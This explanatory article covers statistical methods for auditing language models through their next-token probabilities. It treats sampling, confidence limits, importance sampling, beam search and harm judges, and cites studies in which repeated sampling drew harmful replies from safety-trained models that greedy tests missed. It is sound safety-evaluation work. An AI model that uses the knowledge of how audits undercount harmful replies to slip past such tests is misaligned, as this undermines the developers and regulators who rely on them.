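# Auditing Language Models with Next-Token Probabilities

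## How a language model assigns probabilities to its replies

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by picking one of these, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers, regulators and outside researchers audit these models for behaviour that could do harm once the public uses them. They usually send a model a list of awkward requests and read its replies, often only one per request. But a model that draws its words at random can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt. The model's probabilities also cover replies it has not yet produced, so an auditor who can compute with them can estimate how likely a harmful reply is without waiting for one.

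### From scores to the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words. Text in other languages is split more finely. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can read and write. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in the experiments in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter et al., 2022), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) gives a figure of 200,019 for gpt-oss, a later OpenAI model.

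For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i. Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context.

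The system must then choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model and prompt yield the same text each time. Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, which can make the text incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traces this incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together probable enough to be drawn often.

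Most systems sample from an adjusted distribution. Temperature is a number τ that divides every score before the softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most probable tokens, approaching greedy decoding near zero, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when one token is nearly certain.

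The table shows these adjustments on an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words. The last two columns show the result of truncation at temperature 1.

| Next token | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
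| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

Any probability that an auditor reports depends on these settings as well as on the model. Truncation makes any reply that contains a removed token impossible, when it would otherwise be only improbable. Lowering the temperature can have a similar effect in practice. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's replies to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

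### From one token to a whole reply

The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule of probability: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For a prompt x and a reply y of L tokens,

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

In the example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, after "all", gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a finished reply, the product also includes the probability of a special token that marks the end of the text.

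The product of a reply's token probabilities shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Software therefore usually adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities.

### Probability queries

An auditor rarely cares about one reply word for word. The question is usually whether the reply will have some property, such as containing instructions for a weapon. The set of all continuations with that property is the event, and a probability query asks for its total probability. Boyd and colleagues write the query as a sum over the event Q:

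P(reply in Q | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every y in Q

The framework also covers timing and order, such as whether one word will appear before another. Each of these probabilities is defined exactly, as a sum whose terms all come from the model.

The number of terms makes this difficult, because a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^L sequences of length L. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely GPT-2 is to write a given token in third place. An exact answer requires a prediction after each of the roughly 2.5 billion possible two-token openings. The number of continuations is around 10^141 at 30 tokens, the furthest that Boyd and colleagues looked ahead with GPT-2, and around 10^530 for a 100-token reply from gpt-oss. An older type of model, the Markov chain, needs far less computation because its next word depends only on the current one. All histories that end in the same word can share one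 calculation, so the computation grows only as L × V². In a neural language model, the entire history affects each prediction, so different histories need separate calculations even if they end in the same word.

For a few queries, only a small set of replies matters. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the examiner scores only the answer options, so anyone can add up their probabilities. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) contrasts this with open-ended tasks, where many strings lead to the same outcome and nobody can sum their total probability. Harmful replies present the same difficulty as open-ended tasks.

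### Exact strings, events, likeliest replies and stated estimates

Computing the probability of one exact string takes little computation, but that probability can be a very poor substitute for the probability of the event. If a harmful instruction has a million possible wordings, each with probability 10⁻⁹, the event has probability 0.001, and an auditor who scores a single wording gets a figure a million times too small. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that, when a question has a fixed set of answers, the probability of an exact string is the product of three factors: the probability that the reply gives one of the answers, the probability that it gives this answer rather than another, and the probability that it words the answer in exactly this way. Only the second factor reflects the choice between answers. In 49 released models, a change of tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens)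 mostly changed the first factor, so two models can assign different probabilities to the same string without favouring different answers.

The model's most likely reply is also a poor guide, and it is hard to find. Greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, no continuation of A has a probability above 0.3, and one continuation of B has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a reply whose probability is at most 0.18, while the reply that starts with B has a probability of 0.36. Holtzman and colleagues note that an exact search for the most likely sequence is intractable and is usually approximated with beam search, which extends several partial replies at once. The most likely reply may also be worthless as text. In one story-writing example from *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), the most likely continuation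 was empty, with a probability of about 4 in 10,000, slightly higher than that of "Sarah never looked back."

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains why the most likely reply can be so unrepresentative, using the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and in practice never occurs. Any particular sequence with 70 heads is about 100 billion times less likely, but there are roughly 3 × 10²⁵ such sequences, and together they turn up in about 9% of trials.

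In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling in safety tests. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training and used a classifier to label the replies. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. Across the five models, the figures ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with greedy decoding and from 17.9% to 99.5% with repeated sampling. The repeated-sampling figures count a request even if only one of its 10,000 replies was harmful, so they do not show that the models usually complied. But they show that a greedy test with no harmful replies is weak evidence that the probability of one is low enough to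 ignore.

Finally, an auditor could ask the model how likely it is to do something. But the model generates that number like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it equals the summed probability of the replies that make up the event. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared such answers with probabilities taken directly from the model's scores. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model has any special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a similar model. They did not, and agreement simply rose with the similarity between models, for instance when two differed only in their random starting point.

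That result concerns judgements about language. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that it rests on a failure to find an effect, while other experiments have found that some models can recognise their own outputs or learn to predict them. Later studies ask models about their own conduct. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks a model to state the probabilities of the verdicts it might reach on an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models to predict their own actions in specified situations, and its title describes their self-reports as generic. A model's stated estimate may still be useful, but it needs to be checked against the model's actual probabilities and cannot replace them.

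### Naive sampling and the meaning of a clean record

Auditors estimate the sum because nobody can write it out. In the baseline method, naive sampling, they draw n replies from the model, count the k that belong to the event, and report k/n. This needs no access to the probabilities, works for any property that a judge can recognise, and is right on average, but it takes many draws when the event is rare. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 draws yield one harmful reply on average and none about 37% of the time. An estimate with a typical error of 10% would take about a million draws for each prompt.

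A count therefore needs a margin of error. The standard choice for small counts is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and contains every rate that the observed count, k, does not make implausible. The upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or lower would have only a small chance, α, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or higher would have that chance. A two-sided 95% interval divides the 5% between the two ends. Angell and colleagues mention the case of 10 harmful replies in 10,000, for which the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower.

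The count that matters most in safety work is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the one-sided upper limit

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. Specialists in drug safety call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of an event from a trial does not show that there is no risk, and the same warning applies here.

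If an auditor samples 1,000 replies to one prompt and none is harmful, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.00299. The rule of three gives 0.003. A model with a harm rate just under that limit would produce close to 3,000 harmful replies if people sent the same prompt a million times. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, with α/2 in place of α, which raises the limit to 0.0037. The lower limit is zero in either case. An auditor would need about three million replies, none harmful, to lower the one-sided upper limit to one in a million.

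All of this applies to independent draws from one model, at one setting, in reply to one prompt, with the replies labelled by one judge. Claims about deployed systems are much broader, and the central question for this kind of audit is under what conditions a computed probability can support them.

The event must capture the harm that people care about, and the estimate must be close to the model's true probability of that event. The prompts, and the user's later turns in a conversation, must resemble what users send. Reading the result as a forecast also requires calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies observed later. The system that the public uses must match the one that the auditor examined, including its sampling settings.

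## Asking whether one thing will appear before another

An auditor may want to know whether a model will write one thing before another. For example, when a user asks how much of a medicine to take, it matters whether the model writes "doctor" before "mg" or only afterwards. In 2022 Boyd and colleagues set out a general way to compute the probability of one item appearing before another, for any model that predicts one item at a time. Their examples come from shopping, phone use, online courses and text, and none is an audit. But the method also applies to a chatbot's reply, because it requires only next-token probabilities.

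### Five types of query

The table lists the five types of query that Boyd and colleagues define and how much computation an exact answer to each takes. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and K is the horizon, the number of future tokens the query covers. A token's hitting time is the step at which it first occurs.

| Question | Continuations that count | Predictions for an exact answer (order of magnitude) |
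|---|---|---|
| What comes next? | a at step 1 | 1 |
| What comes K steps from now? | a at step K, anything before it | V^(K−1) |
| When does a first appear? | a at step K and not earlier | (V−1)^(K−1) |
| Does a appear before b? | a at some step, with neither a nor b earlier | (V−2)^K if the search stops at step K |
| How often does a appear in K steps? | a at exactly n of the K steps | C(K, n) × (V−1)^(K−n) |

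C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n positions out of K. It matters less than it seems to when the vocabulary is large, because each position that a fills removes a factor of V−1. Even with a small vocabulary, longer queries soon become unmanageable. One of the datasets records which of 88 phone apps a person opens. Computing the exact probability that a given app first appears at the eleventh step would take 87¹⁰ predictions, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. In a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, each prediction also takes longer as the text before it grows.

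All five events can be split into non-overlapping pieces, each defined by a list of the tokens allowed at every step. For "a first appears at step 3", the list allows any token except a at steps 1 and 2, and only a at step 3. Sets can replace single tokens, so an auditor could ask whether any token for a unit of dosage will appear before any token for a medical professional. The auditor has to be able to list the tokens, which is easy for words but much harder for a topic or a harm, because a reply can express either without using any particular word.

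### "A before B" as a sum over hitting times

Token a can come before b in many ways. It can appear at step 1, or at step 2 after one token that is neither a nor b, or at step 3 after two such tokens, and so on. No two of these can happen in the same reply, so their probabilities add up:

P(a before b) = Σₖ P(a at step k, neither a nor b at steps 1 to k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term is the probability that a first appears at a particular step and b has not appeared before then. The sum has infinitely many terms, so in practice the auditor stops at some horizon.

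An example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows the effect of stopping once *a* or *b* appears. Suppose the probabilities at the first step are 0.1 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*. If the first token is *c*, the probabilities at the second step are 0.3 for *a*, 0.1 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*. If the first token is *a* or *b*, later tokens can't change which of the two came first.

| Outcome | Settled at step 1 | Settled at step 2 | Total after two steps |
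|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| b first | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.36 |
| neither yet | – | – | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Without a limit on length, the probability that a comes first is between 0.28 and 0.64. It would be 0.64 if a came first in every undecided reply. The probability that b comes first is between 0.36 and 0.72.

After two steps b is ahead, and an auditor who reported only the two totals would probably conclude that b usually comes first. That may be wrong. Suppose the model keeps giving the second-step probabilities for as long as it writes c. It is then a Markov chain, and Boyd (2024), in *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives a formula for that case:

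P(a before b) = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.55

So *a* comes first more often than *b*, although *b* led at the horizon. Leaving out the undecided replies and rescaling the rest does not correct this either, because it tacitly assumes that the undecided replies will split as the decided ones did. It puts the share for *a* at 0.28 / 0.64, or 44%.

"Neither yet" is therefore a separate outcome, and an audit has to report its probability together with the horizon. Boyd and colleagues call this the unaccounted probability. To derive their limits, they assume that a or b eventually appears, so that the probabilities of "a before b" and "b before a" add up to one. That may be reasonable for a stream of app use, but a chatbot's reply ends, and many replies will contain neither token. The range from 0.28 to 0.64 still holds in that case, but subtracting the probability of "a first" from one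 no longer gives the probability of "b first". An audit of replies should separate those that ended with neither token from those that were still running at the horizon, because only the second group could still change the result.

How much remains undecided depends on how common the tokens are. On most of the smaller datasets, whose vocabularies have fewer than 100 items, Boyd and colleagues found that looking about 30 steps ahead brought the undecided probability below 10%. Phone apps were the exception, because people tend to return to the app they have just used, which delays the first appearance of either of the two apps in question. Rare words in a large vocabulary leave much more undecided. If two tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step, 98% of replies contain neither in the first 100 tokens.

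Boyd and colleagues also offer a query that avoids the infinite sum. It gives the probability that b did not come before a, given that a appears within K steps. This probability is exactly defined at any horizon K. But it describes only the replies that contain a, and it can be close to one even if the model almost never writes a. To learn how often users see a warning first, an auditor needs the unconditional probability.

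Boyd and colleagues used the phone data to work through an example with sets of items. They estimated how likely a person is to open a social media app before contacting someone directly by call, text, email or video. They constructed histories with different shares of social media use and averaged the estimates over 500 histories for each share. The probability rose roughly linearly with the share. They present this as a demonstration, and it tests the plausibility of the answers more than their accuracy.

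### Importance sampling with forbidden tokens

Beyond a few steps the terms of the sum need estimating. Naive sampling spends most of its draws on replies outside the event. Importance sampling draws from another distribution, the proposal, and corrects for the change. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to a continuation y and q(y) for the probability that the proposal gives to it. For an event Q,

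P(Q) = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)], over every y in Q

The expression on the right is an average. If every draw from q belongs to Q, an auditor can estimate it by drawing continuations from q and averaging their weights p(y)/q(y). The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every continuation in Q that the model can produce.

The ideal proposal would be the model's own distribution, restricted to Q and rescaled to add up to one. Every weight would then equal P(Q), and a single draw would give the exact answer. But rescaling means dividing by P(Q), which is the unknown quantity. Boyd and colleagues apply the restriction one token at a time instead. At each step they set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the others. Let mₖ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step k, after the tokens drawn so far. For an allowed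 token,

q(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) = p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / mₖ

Dividing p by q at step k leaves mₖ, whichever allowed token came up. The weight of the whole draw is then the product of the allowed masses, a form that Boyd derives step by step in the thesis:

w = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_K

A draw of K tokens takes K predictions, as it would in naive sampling, and the model itself needs no retraining.

In the example, the piece "a first at step 2" allows only c at step 1, with a mass of 0.6, and only a at step 2, with a mass of 0.3. The weight is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which agrees with the table. Because only one continuation fits, every draw gives the same weight.

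With a real vocabulary, many different token sequences can lead to a. Suppose that c is really two tokens, d with probability 0.4 and e with probability 0.2, and that a follows d with probability 0.2 and e with probability 0.5. The true answer is still 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The proposal picks d two thirds of the time, which gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and e one third of the time, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the mean weight is 0.18. A naive draw returns 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 20 times that of a weight, so it takes about 20 naive draws to match the precision of one weighted draw.

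The weights matter for more than precision. Of the model's replies in which *a* first appears at step 2, 44% go through *d*, but the proposal goes through *d* 67% of the time because it chooses the first token without regard to how likely *a* is to follow. An auditor who reads the drawn continuations as typical examples of the event would get a distorted picture, even though the weighted average is correct.

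The auditor can use one set of draws for every term of the "A before B" sum, because the restrictions on the early steps are the same in all of them. The auditor samples each draw with both a and b forbidden, and keeps a running product s of the allowed masses, starting at 1. At each step, the auditor adds s × p(a) to the total for "a first" and s × p(b) to the total for "b first", then multiplies s by 1 − p(a) − p(b). At the horizon, s is the estimate for "neither yet". In the three-token example, a single draw reproduces the whole table. With more tokens, each draw gives a different table, and the auditor averages them. Estimates for different steps share their random errors, but each is still correct on average.

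Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean equal to the event's probability, so its variance cannot exceed that of a naive draw, which is either 0 or 1. How much smaller the variance is depends on the model. If most of the event's probability comes from a few unlikely openings that the proposal seldom picks, most weights will be tiny and an occasional one will be large. A modest sample will then usually underestimate the event's probability.

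### Beam search and the hybrid estimator

Beam search can replace the random draws. It drops the least likely partial replies at each step and is normally used to find one probable text, but Boyd and colleagues use it to estimate a query's probability. They restrict the search to continuations that satisfy the query, then add up the model's probabilities for all the complete continuations it has kept. Each of these belongs to the event and is counted only once, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability, with no random error.

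The lower bound can be far below the true probability. In the example with d and e, a search that keeps only one partial reply keeps d, which has probability 0.4, over e, which has 0.2, and ends with a total of 0.08. It drops e even though replies that open with e account for more than half of the event's probability. An audit can therefore use a lower bound to show that a risk is at least a certain size, but the bound by itself can't show that the risk is small.

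The probability that the search has missed has an upper bound. The proposal gives every continuation in the event at least as much probability as the model does, because it divides by masses that are at most one. The missed probability under the model is therefore no larger than the missed probability under the proposal, which the search can compute. In the example, the proposal gives the kept continuation a probability of two thirds, so the missed probability under the model is at most one third. Its actual value is 0.10.

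Boyd and colleagues tried to use this limit in a search that keeps just enough partial replies to cover a chosen share of the proposal's probability. In a character-level test on Shakespeare's text, the number of partial replies it had to keep grew exponentially with the horizon, even for a share of 50%. They left this variant out of their main comparison.

Their hybrid estimator combines search and sampling. Beam search first finds a set B of likely continuations, whose probabilities the auditor adds up exactly. Importance sampling then estimates the rest of the event:

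P(Q) = Σ p(y) over y in B + Σ p(y) over y in Q but not in B

The proposal for the second part must never return a continuation that the first part has already counted. The program stores the search as a tree, sets the probability of each finished path in B to zero, and updates the branches above it so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. It samples from this altered tree as far as the tree reaches, then continues with the ordinary proposal. To decide how many partial replies to keep, the method sorts the candidates by probability at each step and cuts the list where it splits most naturally into a high group and a low group.

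In the example with d and e, the search contributes 0.08 for the path through d. Only the path through e remains, so every sample returns 0.10 and the hybrid gives exactly 0.18. In general, moving one more continuation into the exact part does not always lower the variance, and Boyd and colleagues derive the condition under which it does. The hybrid also cannot reuse draws across steps, because the paths it excludes from sampling differ from one query to the next.

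### How accurate the estimates were in 2022

The main experiments used four datasets with small vocabularies: the product categories of Amazon reviews (29 items), phone apps (88), student actions in online courses (98) and the text characters in Shakespeare's works (67). For each, Boyd and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network older than the transformer. They took 1,000 sequences from the test data, gave the network the first five items of each, and estimated the probability that a chosen item would first appear exactly K steps later, with K from 3 to 11. The chosen item was always the one at that position in the real sequence. All methods had the same number of calls to the model.

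Accuracy was measured by relative error, which is the gap between the estimate and the true probability, divided by the true probability. For horizons of up to four steps, the true probability was calculated exactly. For longer horizons, it was estimated by importance sampling with 10,000 to 100,000 draws. This reference estimate used the same proposal as one of the methods under test, so if both missed a large contribution to the probability, it would not show up as an error.

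The median error grew with the horizon on all four datasets, and for beam search it grew steeply on three of them. Importance sampling degraded less, and the hybrid had the lowest error on every dataset at every horizon. Ten times the computation cut the error of importance sampling and the hybrid to about a third, as expected for a random estimate. At these budgets, naive sampling consistently returned zero, a relative error of 100%.

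Another test covered up to 100 steps, with 100 histories per dataset. The query was which item would appear at step K, regardless of what came before it. This query excludes no items before the last step, so the method samples ordinary continuations and averages the probabilities the model assigns to the item at step K. The table shows the median relative error in percent.

| Dataset | Draws | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
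|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 10,000 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Phone apps | 1,000 | 48.0 | 59.1 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| Phone apps | 10,000 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 15.6 |
| Shakespeare | 1,000 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| Shakespeare | 10,000 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Online courses | 1,000 | 30.4 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Online courses | 10,000 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 |

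Beyond about five steps the error mostly levels off, and on the course data it falls. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the opening matters less as the sequence goes on, so the predictions settle towards the same long-run frequencies whatever came first. The error varies more between datasets than between horizons. With 1,000 draws, the error at 100 steps is about 7% for reviews and 60% for phone apps. Over horizons of 4 to 15 steps, the proposal improved on naive sampling on every dataset, but its advantage shrank as the horizon grew.

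Much of the variation is due to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different continuations. When entropy is low, a few continuations hold most of the probability and beam search can find them. This is true of the phone data, the only dataset on which beam search did not fall far behind. No manageable list of continuations covers much of the event when entropy is high. Boyd and colleagues tested this directly by raising the models' temperature, which flattens their distributions. The error of beam search climbed towards 100%, while that of importance sampling fell towards zero because the weights in a nearly flat distribution are nearly equal, so a few samples are enough.

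Language models with large vocabularies belong at the high-entropy end. Boyd and colleagues tested GPT-2 (the version with about 350 million parameters) on 100 passages from Wikipedia articles. With a budget of around 1,000 draws, importance sampling had a median relative error of 11% at three steps and 13% at four, compared with 51% and 82% for beam search. The main comparison covered only those two lengths, but an appendix adds results for five steps, where the error was about 14% for sampling and 94% for beam search. The hybrid required too much computation to include, so its lead on the small datasets was not tested on GPT-2.

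They did use GPT-2 to estimate when a sentence would end, looking up to 30 tokens ahead from openings such as "In my opinion". With the same amount of computation, importance sampling had about a sixth of the variance of naive sampling. But this illustration used only four openings, and lower variance is weaker evidence than a check against exact answers.

For someone auditing a chatbot, these results support the method more than any particular level of accuracy. Replies run to hundreds of tokens, but the GPT-2 test stopped at five. The targets were items that had actually occurred, so they were likelier than the rare replies that matter most in safety work. The figures above are medians, so half of the queries had larger errors, and a median doesn't show how large the worst were. The errors of the separate hitting-time terms can also add up in an "A before B" query. All of these errors are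 measured against the model's own probability, and Boyd and colleagues leave open whether that probability matches what happens in the world.

### Events in continuous time and later uses

*Probabilistic Querying of Continuous-Time Event Sequences* (Boyd, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to events with time stamps, such as purchases or page views. Models of such data give each type of event an intensity, which is its expected rate at each moment. To forbid a type, the method sets its intensity to zero, and the weight of a draw becomes exp(−∫λ(t)dt), where λ is the total intensity of the forbidden types under the original model. For "A before B", the method stops at a cut-off time, computes lower and upper limits on the probability, and reports their midpoint. In the three-token example the midpoint would be 0.46, which divides the undecided probability equally between a and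 b.

They prove that the method has lower variance than naive sampling, except in degenerate cases, for queries that only forbid certain types of event during certain periods. On three datasets of user behaviour, the variance for hitting times was about 1,000 times lower on average. For queries about the type of the nth event, regardless of when it happened, the median gain was only about twofold.

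Later work used the same ideas for other purposes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to a model's inputs to find those that lead to a rare output. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, prevent a model from generating the token for a medical outcome while it simulates a patient's record, and compute the risk of that outcome from the probabilities the token would otherwise have had. They matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations per patient with a median of about a third as many simulated tokens, and with less than an eightieth as many for the rarest outcomes. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, reuse the next-token probabilities from texts already sampled. Their estimates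 of the frequencies of word sequences in GPT-2's output had a median variance about 1% of that of naive sampling with the same amount of computation.

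## Turning a topic or a harm into an event that can be counted

The method of Boyd and colleagues requires a list of tokens, which an auditor cannot supply for a topic such as self-harm or a harm such as usable instructions for a weapon. The auditor instead needs a judge, which is a rule for deciding whether any given reply belongs to the event. Nazeri and colleagues mention a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier and human moderators as possible judges. Many auditors now give written criteria to a general-purpose language model and use it as the judge.

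The computed probability is the probability of a positive verdict, which may differ from the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted a reply as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have kept every estimated probability the same or raised it, with no change in the models.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

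Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. One reply is a refusal: "I can't help you build a bomb." Another gives working steps but calls the bomb only "the device". A third opens with a refusal and gives the steps 300 tokens later, as part of a story.

A word list containing "bomb" counts the refusal, misses the paraphrase, and counts the late turn only if the word appears somewhere in the reply. Adding "device" would catch the paraphrase, but also many harmless replies about phones. A program can apply a word list token by token, so the forbidden-token proposal works with one, but the list can be very inaccurate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector that searched for fixed strings labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model used as a judge on the same material agreed well with a human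 annotator.

A classifier trained on labelled replies can tell a refusal from a paraphrased set of instructions if its training data contained enough of both. It takes little compute to run, but its training labels fix the definition of harm. With a prompted language model, the auditor can change the definition by rewriting the criteria, but the results can be less accurate. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) tested ways to identify which option a chatbot had chosen in its written answer to a survey question. String matching was right 55% of the time. A prompted language model was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four, and the same model reached 99% after training on 1,000 labelled answers.

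Harm is harder to recognise than a choice between options. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Models can also make the same mistakes as a word list. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged harmless replies that contained sensitive vocabulary and missed harmful content presented as information.

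A judge that sees only the start of a reply misses any harm that appears later. The auditor therefore has to generate longer replies, and any length limit becomes part of the event's definition. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sampled continuations of up to 512 tokens, so its event excludes any harm after that point. Some methods also need verdicts on unfinished replies. For these verdicts, Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful.

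### One idea, many wordings

An auditor could do without a judge by computing the probability of one harmful phrase. Jones and colleagues did something similar in forecasting work that Angell and colleagues describe as limited to hand-crafted proxies. But one phrase gets only part of the probability of an idea, because the rest is spread over other ways of wording it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

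Their remedy divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording is improbable in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one science test, OpenBookQA, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on another, the easy part of ARC, from 74% to 63%. The resulting scores are ratios that do not add up to one, so they can help an auditor rank answers but cannot show how likely an idea is.

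That takes a sum over wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount that a single-wording score leaves out:

missing probability = Σ [P(any wording of the answer) − P(the listed wording)], over all listed answers

The same reasoning gives an auditor lower and upper limits on the probability of an event. If the harmful phrases on the auditor's list have a total probability of 0.001, and replies known to be harmless have a total of 0.95, the probability of the event lies between 0.001 and 0.05. With long replies, almost all the probability belongs to texts that nobody has listed, so the limits are too wide to be useful.

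A similar problem occurs with tokens, because one string can be split into them in several ways. GPT-2 has a token for "the", but it can also produce the word as "t" and "he" or as "th" and "e". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, found hundreds of such splits for "Hello, world". The tokenizer always produces the same standard split, so the others never appear in training, but the softmax still gives them some probability. The exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, and there is no known efficient method for computing that sum in general.

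For most text, the standard split is a good approximation. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that this split holds most of the probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that the gap in log-likelihood is usually no more than 0.5%, though it is larger for long, complex words. Even a gap this small can noticeably change the probability. The texts in one of Vieira and colleagues' test sets average about −160 bits in log-probability under Llama-3.1-8B. For such a text, 0.5% is 0.8 bits, which would make the true probability about 1.7 times the standard figure.

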